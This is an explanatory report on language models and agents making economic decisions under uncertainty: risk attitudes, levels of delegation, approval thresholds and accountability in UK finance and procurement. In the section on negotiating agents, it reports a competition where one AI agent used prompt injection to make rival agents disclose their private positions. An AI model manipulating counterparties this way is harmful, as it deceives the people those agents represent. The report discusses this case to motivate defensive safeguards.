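# Using language models to support or make economic decisions under uncertainty

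## Decision support, agents and attitudes to risk

Businesses now use language models to help with economic decisions that have uncertain results, such as how much stock to buy, whom to lend to and what price to set. These decisions trade a better average result against the risk of a bad one. A model that recommends or makes the choice also determines how much risk to accept, even if nobody gave it instructions about risk.

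In decision support, a model informs a choice that a person makes. Suppose a shop orders a fresh product once a week. Each unit costs 3 and sells for 12, and the shop throws away whatever is left at the end of the week. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. These figures come from *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), an experiment in which models placed such orders for 15 rounds. Textbooks call this the newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who cannot sell yesterday's news. The manager types the figures into a chatbot and asks how many units to order. The chatbot recommends 225 and gives a paragraph of reasons. The manager then remembers that roadworks will close the street on Monday, and orders 180.

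Now suppose the shop connects the same model to its stock system and to the supplier's ordering page. On Thursday night the model reads the stock level, looks up the price, calculates that the shop needs 225 and sends the order. The supplier replies that it has only 200, so the model buys the other 25 elsewhere. The manager finds out when the van arrives. The calculation may be identical in both versions, but in this one the roadworks don't affect the order unless somebody put them in the data. The shop is the principal here, meaning the person or organisation that the model chooses for and that bears the result.

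### What turns a model into an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. They then train it further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and, for many recent models, work through mathematical problems. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compares risky choices by 20 models, points out that developers do not explicitly design models to maximise expected payoff and that models do not necessarily behave like people. Any readiness a model has to take risks is largely a by-product of training for other things.

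On its own, a language model can only produce text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it instructions, tools (functions that other software runs when the model's output calls for them) and a loop that feeds the results back to it. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes a short definition from Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into steps in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes what happened and repeats. The software around the model turns its text into actions and the outcomes back into text. An organisation can also set this software to pause for human approval.

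Unlike an agent, a fixed script such as "If stock falls below 50, order 100" follows the same rule every time, so anyone can read in advance what it will do. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes what it calls workflows, in which programmers set the steps beforehand, from agents, which direct their own steps and use of tools. Business processes often mix the two. An agentic workflow is a business process in which one or more agents carry out some of the steps and make some of the choices.

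Two designs for stock ordering show how a language model can take part in the decision. In *Flowr* (2026), a system for supermarket chains, an agent takes demand forecasts and stock levels, compares suppliers on price, quality history and reliability, and drafts purchase orders for a person to approve. One set-up tested in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) uses a standard formula to calculate the order from past demand. The model sees the result and the formula's assumptions (stable demand and on-time deliveries), and may override the result. The model's judgement matters in this set-up mainly when it decides that the assumptions have failed. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that most business use so far was either advisory or tightly limited.

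### Known odds and estimated ones

The shop had probabilities to work with, but many businesses do not. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between these situations. He used "risk" for cases where people know how the outcomes are distributed, either by calculation or from past records, and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to have a track record.

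The odds of a die roll can be calculated, and fire insurers can estimate their risks from records. Champagne makers face even less uncertainty because a nearly constant share of their bottles bursts, so they treat the breakage as a cost like any other. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* contrasts these cases with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the works. The manufacturer can do many calculations, but the result is still an estimate, and there are too few similar expansions to count how often such estimates are wrong. Knight thought most business decisions were of this sort, with every gradation between the two extremes. A weekly milk order is fairly close to the champagne case, while a new product line, or a price change after a rival opens across the road, is much closer to the manufacturer's decision.

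People still have to act on their estimates. Knight observed that a person faced with a single case expresses an opinion as odds and treats it like any other probability. Decision theory allows for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out one version for given probabilities and another for the chooser's own degrees of belief, both using the same formula. When the odds are estimated, the answer is only as reliable as the estimate. Some people also dislike not knowing the odds. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Economists call this ambiguity aversion and distinguish it from risk aversion.

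### One gamble, three attitudes

Consider a gamble that pays 20 with a probability of 50% and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10

The gamble may not be worth 10 to everyone. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli discussed a lottery ticket that offers the same gamble with the prize multiplied by a thousand, a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, retells his argument that paying 9,000 ducats for the ticket makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper. Both men face the same prizes and chances, so the money must be worth something different to each. Utility is a number for that worth, and it need not rise in proportion to money. Expected utility is calculated like expected value, with utilities in place of sums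 of money.

Suppose a chooser's utility is the square root of money. Then 20 has a utility of √20, or about 4.472, and nothing has a utility of 0. The expected utility of the gamble is

0.5 × 4.472 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.236

The sure amount with that same utility is 2.236² = 5. This is the certainty equivalent, the sum that the chooser values exactly as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, here as a share of the expected value: (10 − 5) / 10 = 50%. Our chooser would give up half of the average return to be rid of the risk. Other utility functions give other answers for the same gamble:

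| Risk attitude | Utility of an amount x | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √x | 2.236 | 5 | 50% |
| Risk-neutral | x | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Risk-seeking | x² | 200 | 14.14 | −41% |

The 50% premium applies to a chooser who starts with nothing. A chooser with the same square-root utility but 100 in the bank is in the position of Bernoulli's rich man. The gamble's two outcomes now have utilities of √120 and √100, so the gamble is worth about 9.77 and the premium falls to roughly 2%.

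A language model choosing for a principal under uncertainty needs to know how strongly the principal prefers each outcome, as well as how they rank the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10, carrying the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella is better, by 4.4 to 4.

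The shop's order works the same way. A missed sale costs the shop 9 in profit and a leftover unit costs it 3, so one more unit raises expected profit as long as the chance of selling it is above 3 / (3 + 9) = 25%. That rule gives an order of 225 units and an expected profit of 1,017. Ordering 150 lowers expected profit to 903, but the shop then loses money in 12% of weeks instead of 19%, and its worst weekly loss is 438 instead of 663. A risk-neutral shop would order 225, but one that could not survive a loss of 600 might sensibly order 150 and give up an average of 114 a week.

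Real people don't fit any single row of the table. Knight, following Adam Smith, noted that they will stake a little on a big prize at poor odds, yet refuse a small chance of a large loss when the odds are in their favour. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe such habits. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, rather than as total wealth. They show loss aversion, weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Someone who counts losses double will turn down a coin toss that wins 12 or loses 10, because 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −4, although its expected value is +1. People also distort probabilities, typically treating small chances as larger than they are. Framing matters too, because wording can shift the reference point. "We will sell 100 of the 300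 units" and "we will bin 200 of the 300 units" describe the same week, but may lead to different orders. Ge and colleagues fitted this kind of theory to the choices of models and of 360 people, and used a risk-neutral chooser as their other benchmark. Neither benchmark describes all models, because models differ in their attitudes to risk.

### Belief, attitude and luck

Suppose the shop's agent orders 225 units, only 40 customers turn up, and the shop loses 195. The agent's belief about demand may have been wrong. If the sales records really pointed to a range of 1 to 150, even a risk-neutral shop should have ordered only 113. A wrong belief calls for better data or a better forecaster. Alternatively, the belief may have been sound, but the agent's attitude to risk did not suit the principal. A shop with no reserves would have been better off with 150 units, which earn a profit of 30 even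 when only 40 customers come. In that case the agent needs different instructions or further training. If the belief and the attitude were both right, the loss was bad luck and the agent needs no change, since demand is 40 or less in 13% of weeks.

A language model's attitude to risk can easily be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, missed more than half of clear medical emergencies, which looks like poor diagnosis. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 576 of the same cases to GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, and to several other models. In separate queries, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. The probabilities distinguished emergencies from other cases well, scoring between 0.95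 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every emergency ranks above every other case.

The probability at which the model sent the patient to hospital varied. If a missed emergency is *r* times as bad as a needless visit, the right threshold is 1 / (1 + *r*), which is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and about 9% when *r* is ten. The shop's 25% threshold follows the same rule, with a missed sale three times as costly as a leftover. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to count a missed emergency five or ten times as heavily, the share of emergencies it handled correctly rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

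That doesn't account for everything. Even at the same rate of false alarms, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than it could have using GPT-5-mini's probabilities, so the service may not have applied any single consistent weighting. The researchers also could not rerun the service, because that version is gone and its instructions are secret. A cost ratio isn't quite a risk attitude in the table's sense, because a risk-neutral chooser needs one too. But like a risk attitude, it depends on the principal's values, and better forecasting cannot supply it. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates judging a risk from deciding how to act on it, in drone navigation, triage and investment. The models first reported how risky the situation looked, then picked an action on a five-step scale from cautious to bold. If two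 models report the same risk but act differently, they differ in attitude.

Luck is harder to ignore when judging a decision, because people see the result and rarely see the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions to students, with the probabilities stated, and the students rated the same decision higher when it turned out well. The original experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Some of them read about a doctor who decided to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average if they read that the operation had succeeded and 0.45 if they read that it had failed. The bias appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

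Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey grant that an outcome can be informative when the person judging a decision doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that a series of similar cases can correct a probability estimate. The shop can learn almost nothing about its agent from one loss, since an order of 225 leads to a loss in 19% of weeks even with a perfect forecast. But if the shop had ten losses in twenty weeks, the demand estimate would probably be wrong, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one in 500 such runs. To check, the shop needs the agent to record what it expects each week before the sales come in.

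## Deciding how much of a choice to hand over

A shop that uses a language model to order stock can keep the final say on every order, set rules for the model to act within, review only certain orders, or leave all the ordering to the model. This decision also determines whether the choice between a safe order and a bold one reflects the shop's attitude to risk or the model's.

### Four levels of delegation

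| Level | What the agent does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends, and a person acts | Suggests 225 units; the manager places the order |
| Action within fixed rules | Acts alone where rules written beforehand allow it | Refills the shelf to a level the manager chose, from one supplier |
| Action with approval for some steps | Chooses and acts, but pauses at certain steps | Picks the quantity and the supplier; asks before any large order |
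| Broad autonomy | Starts and completes actions with little human involvement at the time | Decides what to stock, how much and from whom; the manager reads a weekly report |

A manager who gets advice from a model can cut a recommended 225 units to 150 if the shop could not survive a bad week. Under fixed rules, whoever wrote them has already chosen how much risk to take. An agent that needs approval for large orders applies its own risk attitude to the small ones. An agent with broad autonomy applies its default risk attitude (the one it shows when its instructions don't specify any) to every order, unless somebody has changed it.

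*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a similar scale based on the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. When someone moves their savings, the AI might explain an account if the person is an operator, compare accounts with them if they are a collaborator, or draw up a switching plan and ask for their preferences if they are a consultant. If they are an approver, it would prepare the transfer for them to sign off. If they are an observer, it would carry out the transfer within limits agreed earlier and keep a log.

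The operator, collaborator and consultant roles all count as advice in the table. The observer role covers a wide range of delegation. A manager who watches an agent refill one shelf to a fixed level is an observer, and so is one who watches an agent run the whole stockroom. How much a firm has delegated therefore depends on the limits on the agent as well as the manager's role.

### How far firms have gone

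The best recent figures come from the Bank of England and the FCA's fourth survey of UK financial firms, published in October in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had agents giving decision support, 46% had agents acting within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% (about two firms) had broadly autonomous agents. Firms could report several levels at once.

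Firms were also more willing to use agents for some tasks than for others. About 16% used them for automated messages to customers, and 34% did so or planned to within a year. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. In November the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of the story. The survey is small and firms described themselves, so its figures are a guide to the firms that answered rather than to the whole industry.

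Other surveys seem to show far more delegation. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. That would be about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey. Much of the gap may come from the word "autonomy", which can cover anything from a fixed reordering rule to an open-ended budget. If autonomy includes acting within predefined rules, the UK figure is at least 46%.

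The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2026 global survey, which Mills cites, found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached the more advanced stages of scaling or transformation. These figures measure adoption, and a firm can be in that 40% without letting a model spend any money. Mills adds that more than half of industry respondents now pilot or deploy agents, mostly with a limited scope and under human oversight.

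### Agents that buy software

Purchasing departments have handed over more than trading desks have. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs a marketplace where companies buy software from many vendors. In May 2026 it announced an interface that lets a customer's own programs accept offers, track charges and update purchase orders (AWS, 2026). In November it added agents that can search for products, review contract terms, check a vendor's security, make the purchase and set up supported software, according to *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* in Fortune (Shao, 2026). A company can give agents a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases go to a person.

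Suppose a product manager asks an agent to build a website that needs a login page. The agent can choose an outside sign-in service, such as Okta's, and start using it. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president responsible for the marketplace, told Shao that nobody should have to approve this. Yanchyshyn would let the agent sign up for a trial, and possibly a month of paid use, to build a working prototype.

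The service may not suit the finished website, the vendor may handle customers' data badly, and the bill may grow, because pay-as-you-go charges depend on how many people log in. A budget that covers only the first payment doesn't account for later charges. A tool that costs $200 a month looks cheap at checkout, but it costs $4,800 if nobody cancels it for two years. The spending limit should therefore apply to the whole commitment, with a date on which the agent must cancel or ask whether to continue.

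The buying company can require a human to decide on all of an agent's purchases, or on all but some categories of product. It can also let an agent buy a tool but have the IT team check how the vendor handles company data. Since December 2025, administrators have also been able to require a purchase order before anyone subscribes (AWS, 2025). This restricts an agent only if the agent cannot issue purchase orders itself.

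Yanchyshyn argues for delegation because AI tools change weekly and approvals can take months. Shao cites a survey by G2, a software review platform, in which 39% of business buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest delay after choosing a vendor. Agents can shorten these reviews as well as skip them. The head of Drata, a company that automates such checks, said its agent compares a vendor's documents with 50 to 60 requirements in minutes and quotes the passage behind each conclusion so a reviewer can verify it. These companies, including AWS, all sell products that benefit from faster purchasing. Even so, an executive at Vanta, another compliance company, expects people to stay involved in every deal worth millions.

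### Agents that negotiate with suppliers

Other agents bargain over the terms of a purchase. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate payment terms and price discounts with its suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone all run AI negotiators at scale and that the terms are binding. Pactum's own figures for Honeywell, a customer it chose as an example, are more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations and a 10% improvement in payment terms.

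The customer's procurement team sets the strategy, limits and approvals. BriefGlance's *Pactum's AI Agent Aims to Automate and Revolutionize Procurement Workflows* lists price thresholds, approval rules and escalation paths (routes for passing a case from the agent to a person) among Pactum's built-in controls. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* describes a common arrangement in which agents may accept pre-approved clauses and adjust prices within set limits, while people approve those limits and check the risks. At Maersk, the shipping company, a human expert also approves the final agreement.

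The agent still has to take risks within those limits, because it doesn't know how low the supplier will go or when the supplier will walk away. If the supplier offers a 3% discount on a $50,000 purchase, the agent can accept and save $1,500, or hold out for 6%. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of getting the 6% and will otherwise get no discount, the expected saving from holding out is 0.6 × $3,000 = $1,800. A risk-neutral agent would hold out, while a sufficiently risk-averse one would take the $1,500. Both choices stay within any sensible price limit, so the limit alone doesn't determine how much risk the agent takes.

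The supplier may have an agent too. PYMNTS describes a competition led by Jared Curhan of MIT Sloan and Michelle Vaccaro, in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Opponents routinely walked away from an agent built to be ruthless. Another agent did well by using prompt injection (text that hides new instructions in a model's input) to make opponents reveal their private negotiating positions. A buyer that writes its maximum price into its agent's instructions therefore risks revealing it to the supplier. It is safer to give the agent a target price and keep the maximum in separate software that blocks any deal above it, even if the agent has been persuaded to accept one.

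How much to delegate also depends on what would happen otherwise. According to a feature in Procurement Magazine (2026) that favours Pactum, strategic suppliers and major contracts need human judgement, but companies never negotiate with most of their suppliers because they lack the staff. If a company doesn't use a mediocre agent with a small supplier, it may therefore end up paying the list price, whereas an experienced negotiator would handle its largest contracts.

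### Caps, reversibility and approval

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the usual limits in one rule. The agent should ask a person if any of these holds:

- its estimated chance of success is below a chosen threshold;
- the action is irreversible;
- the cost is above the amount it may spend alone.

Some purchases are easier to reverse than others, and a company can often pay for terms that make a purchase easier to reverse. The guide counts purchases as irreversible, which would send every order to a person. But cancelling a free trial costs almost nothing, cancelling a monthly subscription costs at most one month's fee, and returning goods bought on sale or return costs the postage. Yanchyshyn's login example is persuasive mainly because the agent starts with a trial, and the same argument would be weak for a three-year contract. Mills expects a similar pattern in retail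 finance, with more automation for routine actions that firms can easily reverse and stronger controls for high-value ones.

Spending caps need to cover totals as well as single orders. An agent that may spend up to $2,000 per order without asking can buy $20,000 of stock in ten orders. It may split orders without trying to evade the cap, as the shop's agent did when its first supplier ran short and it used a second. A daily or weekly cap limits the total, and a cap per supplier limits the damage if one of them fails to deliver.

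### A worked approval threshold

The right size of order for human approval depends on what a review costs and what it saves. Here is a calculation with invented figures. A review costs $15 of somebody's time, 2% of the agent's orders are wrong, a wrong order loses 40% of its value, and a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones. "Wrong" here means badly judged, not unlucky. For an order of value V, a review saves on average

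0.02 × 0.40 × 0.70 × V = 0.0056 × V

Reviewing an order costs $15 and saves an average of 0.56% of the order's value, so the saving exceeds the cost when the order is above $15 / 0.0056, or about $2,700. Reviewing a $1,000 order saves $5.60 on average, which is less than the review costs, while reviewing a $10,000 order saves $56.

The answer moves a lot with the assumptions:

| One change to the example | Review pays above |
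|---|---|
| None | $2,679 |
| 4% of orders are wrong | $1,339 |
| A wrong order loses all its value | $1,071 |
| The supplier takes wrong orders back, for a 5% loss | $21,429 |
| Reviewers catch 35% of wrong orders | $5,357 |
| A review costs $60 | $10,714 |

Reversibility makes the largest difference in this table. A company that can return wrong orders on good terms could sensibly let its agent place orders twenty times as large as it could if it lost the full price of each wrong order.

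A single threshold treats all orders of the same size alike, although the agent may be far surer of some than of others. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) works out the best rule for an agent that can estimate its own chance of being right. If a human review costs *c* and an error costs *w*, the agent should ask for help whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*w*. That version assumes that escalating a case always prevents the error. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, the saving on a wrong $1,000 order falls from $400 to $280, and the threshold becomes

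1 − 15/280 = 94.6%

An agent needs to be 99.5% sure to place a $10,000 order without asking, but only 73% sure to place a $200 order. If it is 98% sure, it should place a $1,000 order but ask about a $10,000 one.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a systematic bias in the estimates, whether upward or downward, raises the expected cost. Suppose the agent reports 97% confidence in a $1,000 order when its true chance of being right is 90%. It goes ahead, at an expected loss of 10% × $400 = $40. A review would have cost $15, plus an average of $12 for errors the reviewer misses, or $27 in all, so overconfidence raised the expected cost by $13.

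A model may also have a fixed threshold for asking a person, regardless of the costs of errors and reviews. *Act or Escalate?* estimates this threshold by comparing tasks on which the agent's accuracy differs and finding the accuracy at which it passes half of them to a person. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold should be 90%. An agent with a threshold of 70% acts alone too readily, and one with a threshold of 98% wastes its reviewers' time.

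### Where the calculation can fail

The example assumed that reviewers keep catching 70% of errors. Suppose the company places 2,000 orders a month, of which 300 are above the threshold and worth $6,000 each on average. About six of the 300 are wrong and would lose $2,400 each. Catching 70% of these errors saves about $10,000 a month, and the reviews cost $4,500, so they are well worth doing. But the reviewer sees 49 good orders for every bad one, and may start approving orders by habit. If the share of errors caught falls to 20%, the reviews save only about $2,900 a month, which is less than they cost. In this example, the reviews lose money once reviewers catch less than about 31% of errors.

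Lowering the threshold to be safe can make this worse, because it adds more good orders to those people must review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that requests for approval can fail by coming too often, being too technical, or arriving after the real decision. A purchasing manager who sees only the agent's preferred vendor, with the contract ready to sign, has little left to decide. The same work notes that tests of one approval-heavy system do not show whether such supervision stays effective over long periods or with many tasks, so a company can't assume that the 70% from a published study applies to its own staff in their sixth month.

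A purchasing department can measure how carefully its reviewers check an agent's recommendations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, recommends recording how often reviewers approve something without opening the evidence, and having them form their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. It also recommends working out how many cases a threshold will send to people each week before adopting it. The department could also add a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue and count how many its reviewers stop.

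The 2% error rate also needs checking. If people review only large orders, the company won't learn how often the small ones are wrong, so it should check a random sample of those too. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 2% of small orders are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no errors.

Approval rules should depend on the worst plausible loss as well as the size of the invoice, because an average doesn't show how losses are spread. Take 1,000 orders of $2,000 each, all below the threshold. If 20 are wrong and each loses 40%, the total loss is $16,000. The total is the same if 19 of them lose $400 each and one loses $8,400. The calculation gives the same threshold in both cases, but a small company might not survive the $8,400 loss. A loss can easily exceed the price of the order, for instance when a cheap ingredient spoils a whole batch or a $50 tool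 leaks customers' data, which is a good reason to keep security checks on software of any price.

Errors can also arrive together. If the agent reads a wrong price file, it may misjudge 300 orders of $2,000 in a week and lose $240,000, while the 2% average predicts six wrong orders and a loss of $4,800. A weekly cap of $100,000 would have held the loss to $40,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) builds this kind of spread into a model of delegation. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the extent to which errors feed on other unreviewed errors. The cost per action is then

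(1 − *a*) × *c* + *a* × *h* × (1 + β*a*)

Without any spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review everything if the harm is greater than the cost of a review, and otherwise to review nothing. With spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. Setting the slope of the formula to zero gives the best share to leave unreviewed, *a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*), as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. In one of the work's examples, the harm is a third of the cost of a review and the best share is 78%, which corresponds to a β of about 1.28. If a review costs $15, that policy costs about $11.09 per action, against $11.40 with no reviews and $15 with a review of everything. Because the mixture is barely cheaper than full autonomy in this example, a company would need a good estimate of β before relying on the formula. A cap on total spending limits the losses from a run of errors without requiring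 that estimate.

### Who answers for the decision

In UK financial services, at least, a firm is responsible for what its agent does. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026), whether the firm built the system or bought it (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create, and what controls they need, both in real time and under stress. It also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

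Many firms would struggle to show this today. In the Bank and FCA survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems thoroughly, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, as 凤凰网 reports. DIGIT reports that 94% of those who completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

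Responsibility also falls on individuals. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, each important area of a financial firm has a named manager, who must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules there. Mills thinks this works well as long as the AI only advises. When people approve the AI's actions, accountability remains clear, but oversight becomes harder. When people only observe, a manager may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control. Mills found no firm that wanted to change who is accountable, but many that wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. The FCA's board and executives will decide which of Mills's recommendations to adopt.

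A manager in that position would need records of the agent's limits, the reasons for them, and what the reviewers saw and did. The $2,700 calculation could be part of those records if somebody had checked its assumptions against real orders. An approval step would be poor evidence of control if staff accepted everything. Mills warns that oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model.

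Firms will also deal with agents that act for their customers. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments on its instructions. A bank that accepts such a payment may be liable if the agent exceeded its authority.

These rules don't cover a shop that orders too much milk, or a retailer whose agent buys the wrong software. Yanchyshyn says that the buyer is responsible for setting the guardrails on AWS Marketplace, but this is a seller's view, not a legal ruling. Mills, drawing on the Law Commission's work, notes that an AI system has no legal personality under UK law, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The shop has to bear the loss unless its contract with the software's supplier gives it a claim.

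## Working out which risk attitude the decision calls for

A shop that bears its agent's losses has to decide how much risk the agent should take, and the right amount can differ from one decision to the next. Ignoring risk may work well for reordering milk, but it could bankrupt the shop when the agent chooses a warehouse lease. The right amount depends largely on how large the stakes are compared with the shop's resources, how often similar choices come up, whether their results move together, and whether one loss could prevent all later gains.

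### Many small choices

Suppose an agent must choose between a guaranteed 8 and a gamble that pays 20 or nothing with equal probability. A person who faces this choice once might well take the 8, giving up 20% of the gamble's expected value to avoid the risk. A business that faces it 1,000 times would earn 8,000 by always taking the guaranteed amount, but 10,000 on average by always gambling.

The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is 10 for one gamble. For the total of several independent gambles, it grows only with the square root of their number, so for 1,000 of them it is 10 × √1,000, or about 316. Earning less than 8,000 would put the business more than six standard deviations below the average.

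| Number of choices | Always the sure 8 | Average from gambling | Chance that gambling earns less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | 17% |
| 100 | 800 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | About 1 in 10 billion |

A risk-averse agent would cost this business about 2,000 and give it almost no protection. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that managers tend to make the same mistake. They treat each decision as if it were the only one, and so turn down risks that they should accept when the risks are taken together.

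Agents can make far more choices than a person would, so long runs of choices may become more common. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse a single toss but be more willing to accept 100 tosses, which win $12,500 on average and lose money only about 7% of the time.

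The economist Paul Samuelson disputed the idea that repetition can justify a bet. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he described offering his lunch colleagues a coin toss that won $200 or lost $100. One colleague refused but said he would take 100 such tosses. He needed only 34 wins to come out ahead, so his chance of a gain was above 99%. Samuelson objected that the largest possible loss had risen to $10,000 and that the colleague was contradicting himself. If the colleague would refuse a single toss whatever he had won or lost so far, he would want to skip the last of the 100 tosses, so he would prefer 99 to 100. By the same reasoning he would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

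The argument assumes that the colleague would refuse a toss no matter how much he had already won or lost. Samuelson conceded in a footnote that a long series might be worth accepting if single bets became acceptable at higher incomes. For example, a chooser with square-root utility and no money takes the sure 8. With 8 already in hand, the same chooser prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is (√28 + √8) / 2 = 4.06, against √16 = 4 for taking another 8. Somebody who knows that 999 more choices are coming can count on later winnings, so they are not really choosing from a position of having nothing.

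The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that refusing the single bet has odd implications. Under expected utility theory, somebody who would turn down a coin toss that loses $10 or wins $11, however rich they were, must also turn down one that loses $100, no matter how much it could win. Similarly, somebody who always took the sure 8 over the gamble, and whose attitude to a given gamble never changed as they got richer, would refuse a coin toss that lost 17 or won a billion.

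Hardly anyone wants to be that cautious, so a principal should be close to risk-neutral when the stakes are small. A business with square-root utility and 10,000 in the bank would give up only about 0.0025 to avoid the risk in one gamble, but taking the sure 8 instead of gambling costs it 2 on average.

Switching to another theory may not avoid Rabin's problem. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to many of the alternatives. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) reports a reply to Rabin from Cox and Sadiraj, that the problem arises when utility depends on total wealth but not when it depends on income. Basing utility on income may help to describe how people choose, but a business pays its debts out of everything it has, so its total wealth still matters to its decisions.

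Repetition does raise the reserves a business needs if the bets can lose money. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility theory, even for someone who would refuse each one alone. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) found the opposite for people whose aversion to a given gamble falls as they get richer, which is the usual assumption. In one of its calculations, a person needs wealth of $401 to accept a single toss that wins $200 or loses $100, and $1,103 to accept eleven tosses together. The second figure is only $3 more than the person would lose in the worst case, when all eleven tosses lose.

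All these calculations treat the gambles as independent. An agent's choices often aren't, because they rely on the same forecast, the same supplier or the same economy. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.1, which is weak, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is

1,000 × 100 × (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 10,090,000

The standard deviation is then about 3,180, ten times as large as before. If the total follows a bell curve, the chance of earning less than 8,000 is about 26%. Even with a million choices, the chance that gambling does worse is still about 26%.

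The bell curve may also understate the risk. Suppose the market is equally likely to be good or bad, and the gambles win 66% of the time in a good year and 34% in a bad one. The correlation is again about 0.1, but the business earns about 13,200 in a good year and 6,800 in a bad one, so it has a 50% chance of doing worse than the sure 8,000. A business that wants to rely on large numbers of choices therefore has to find out what could make many of them fail together.

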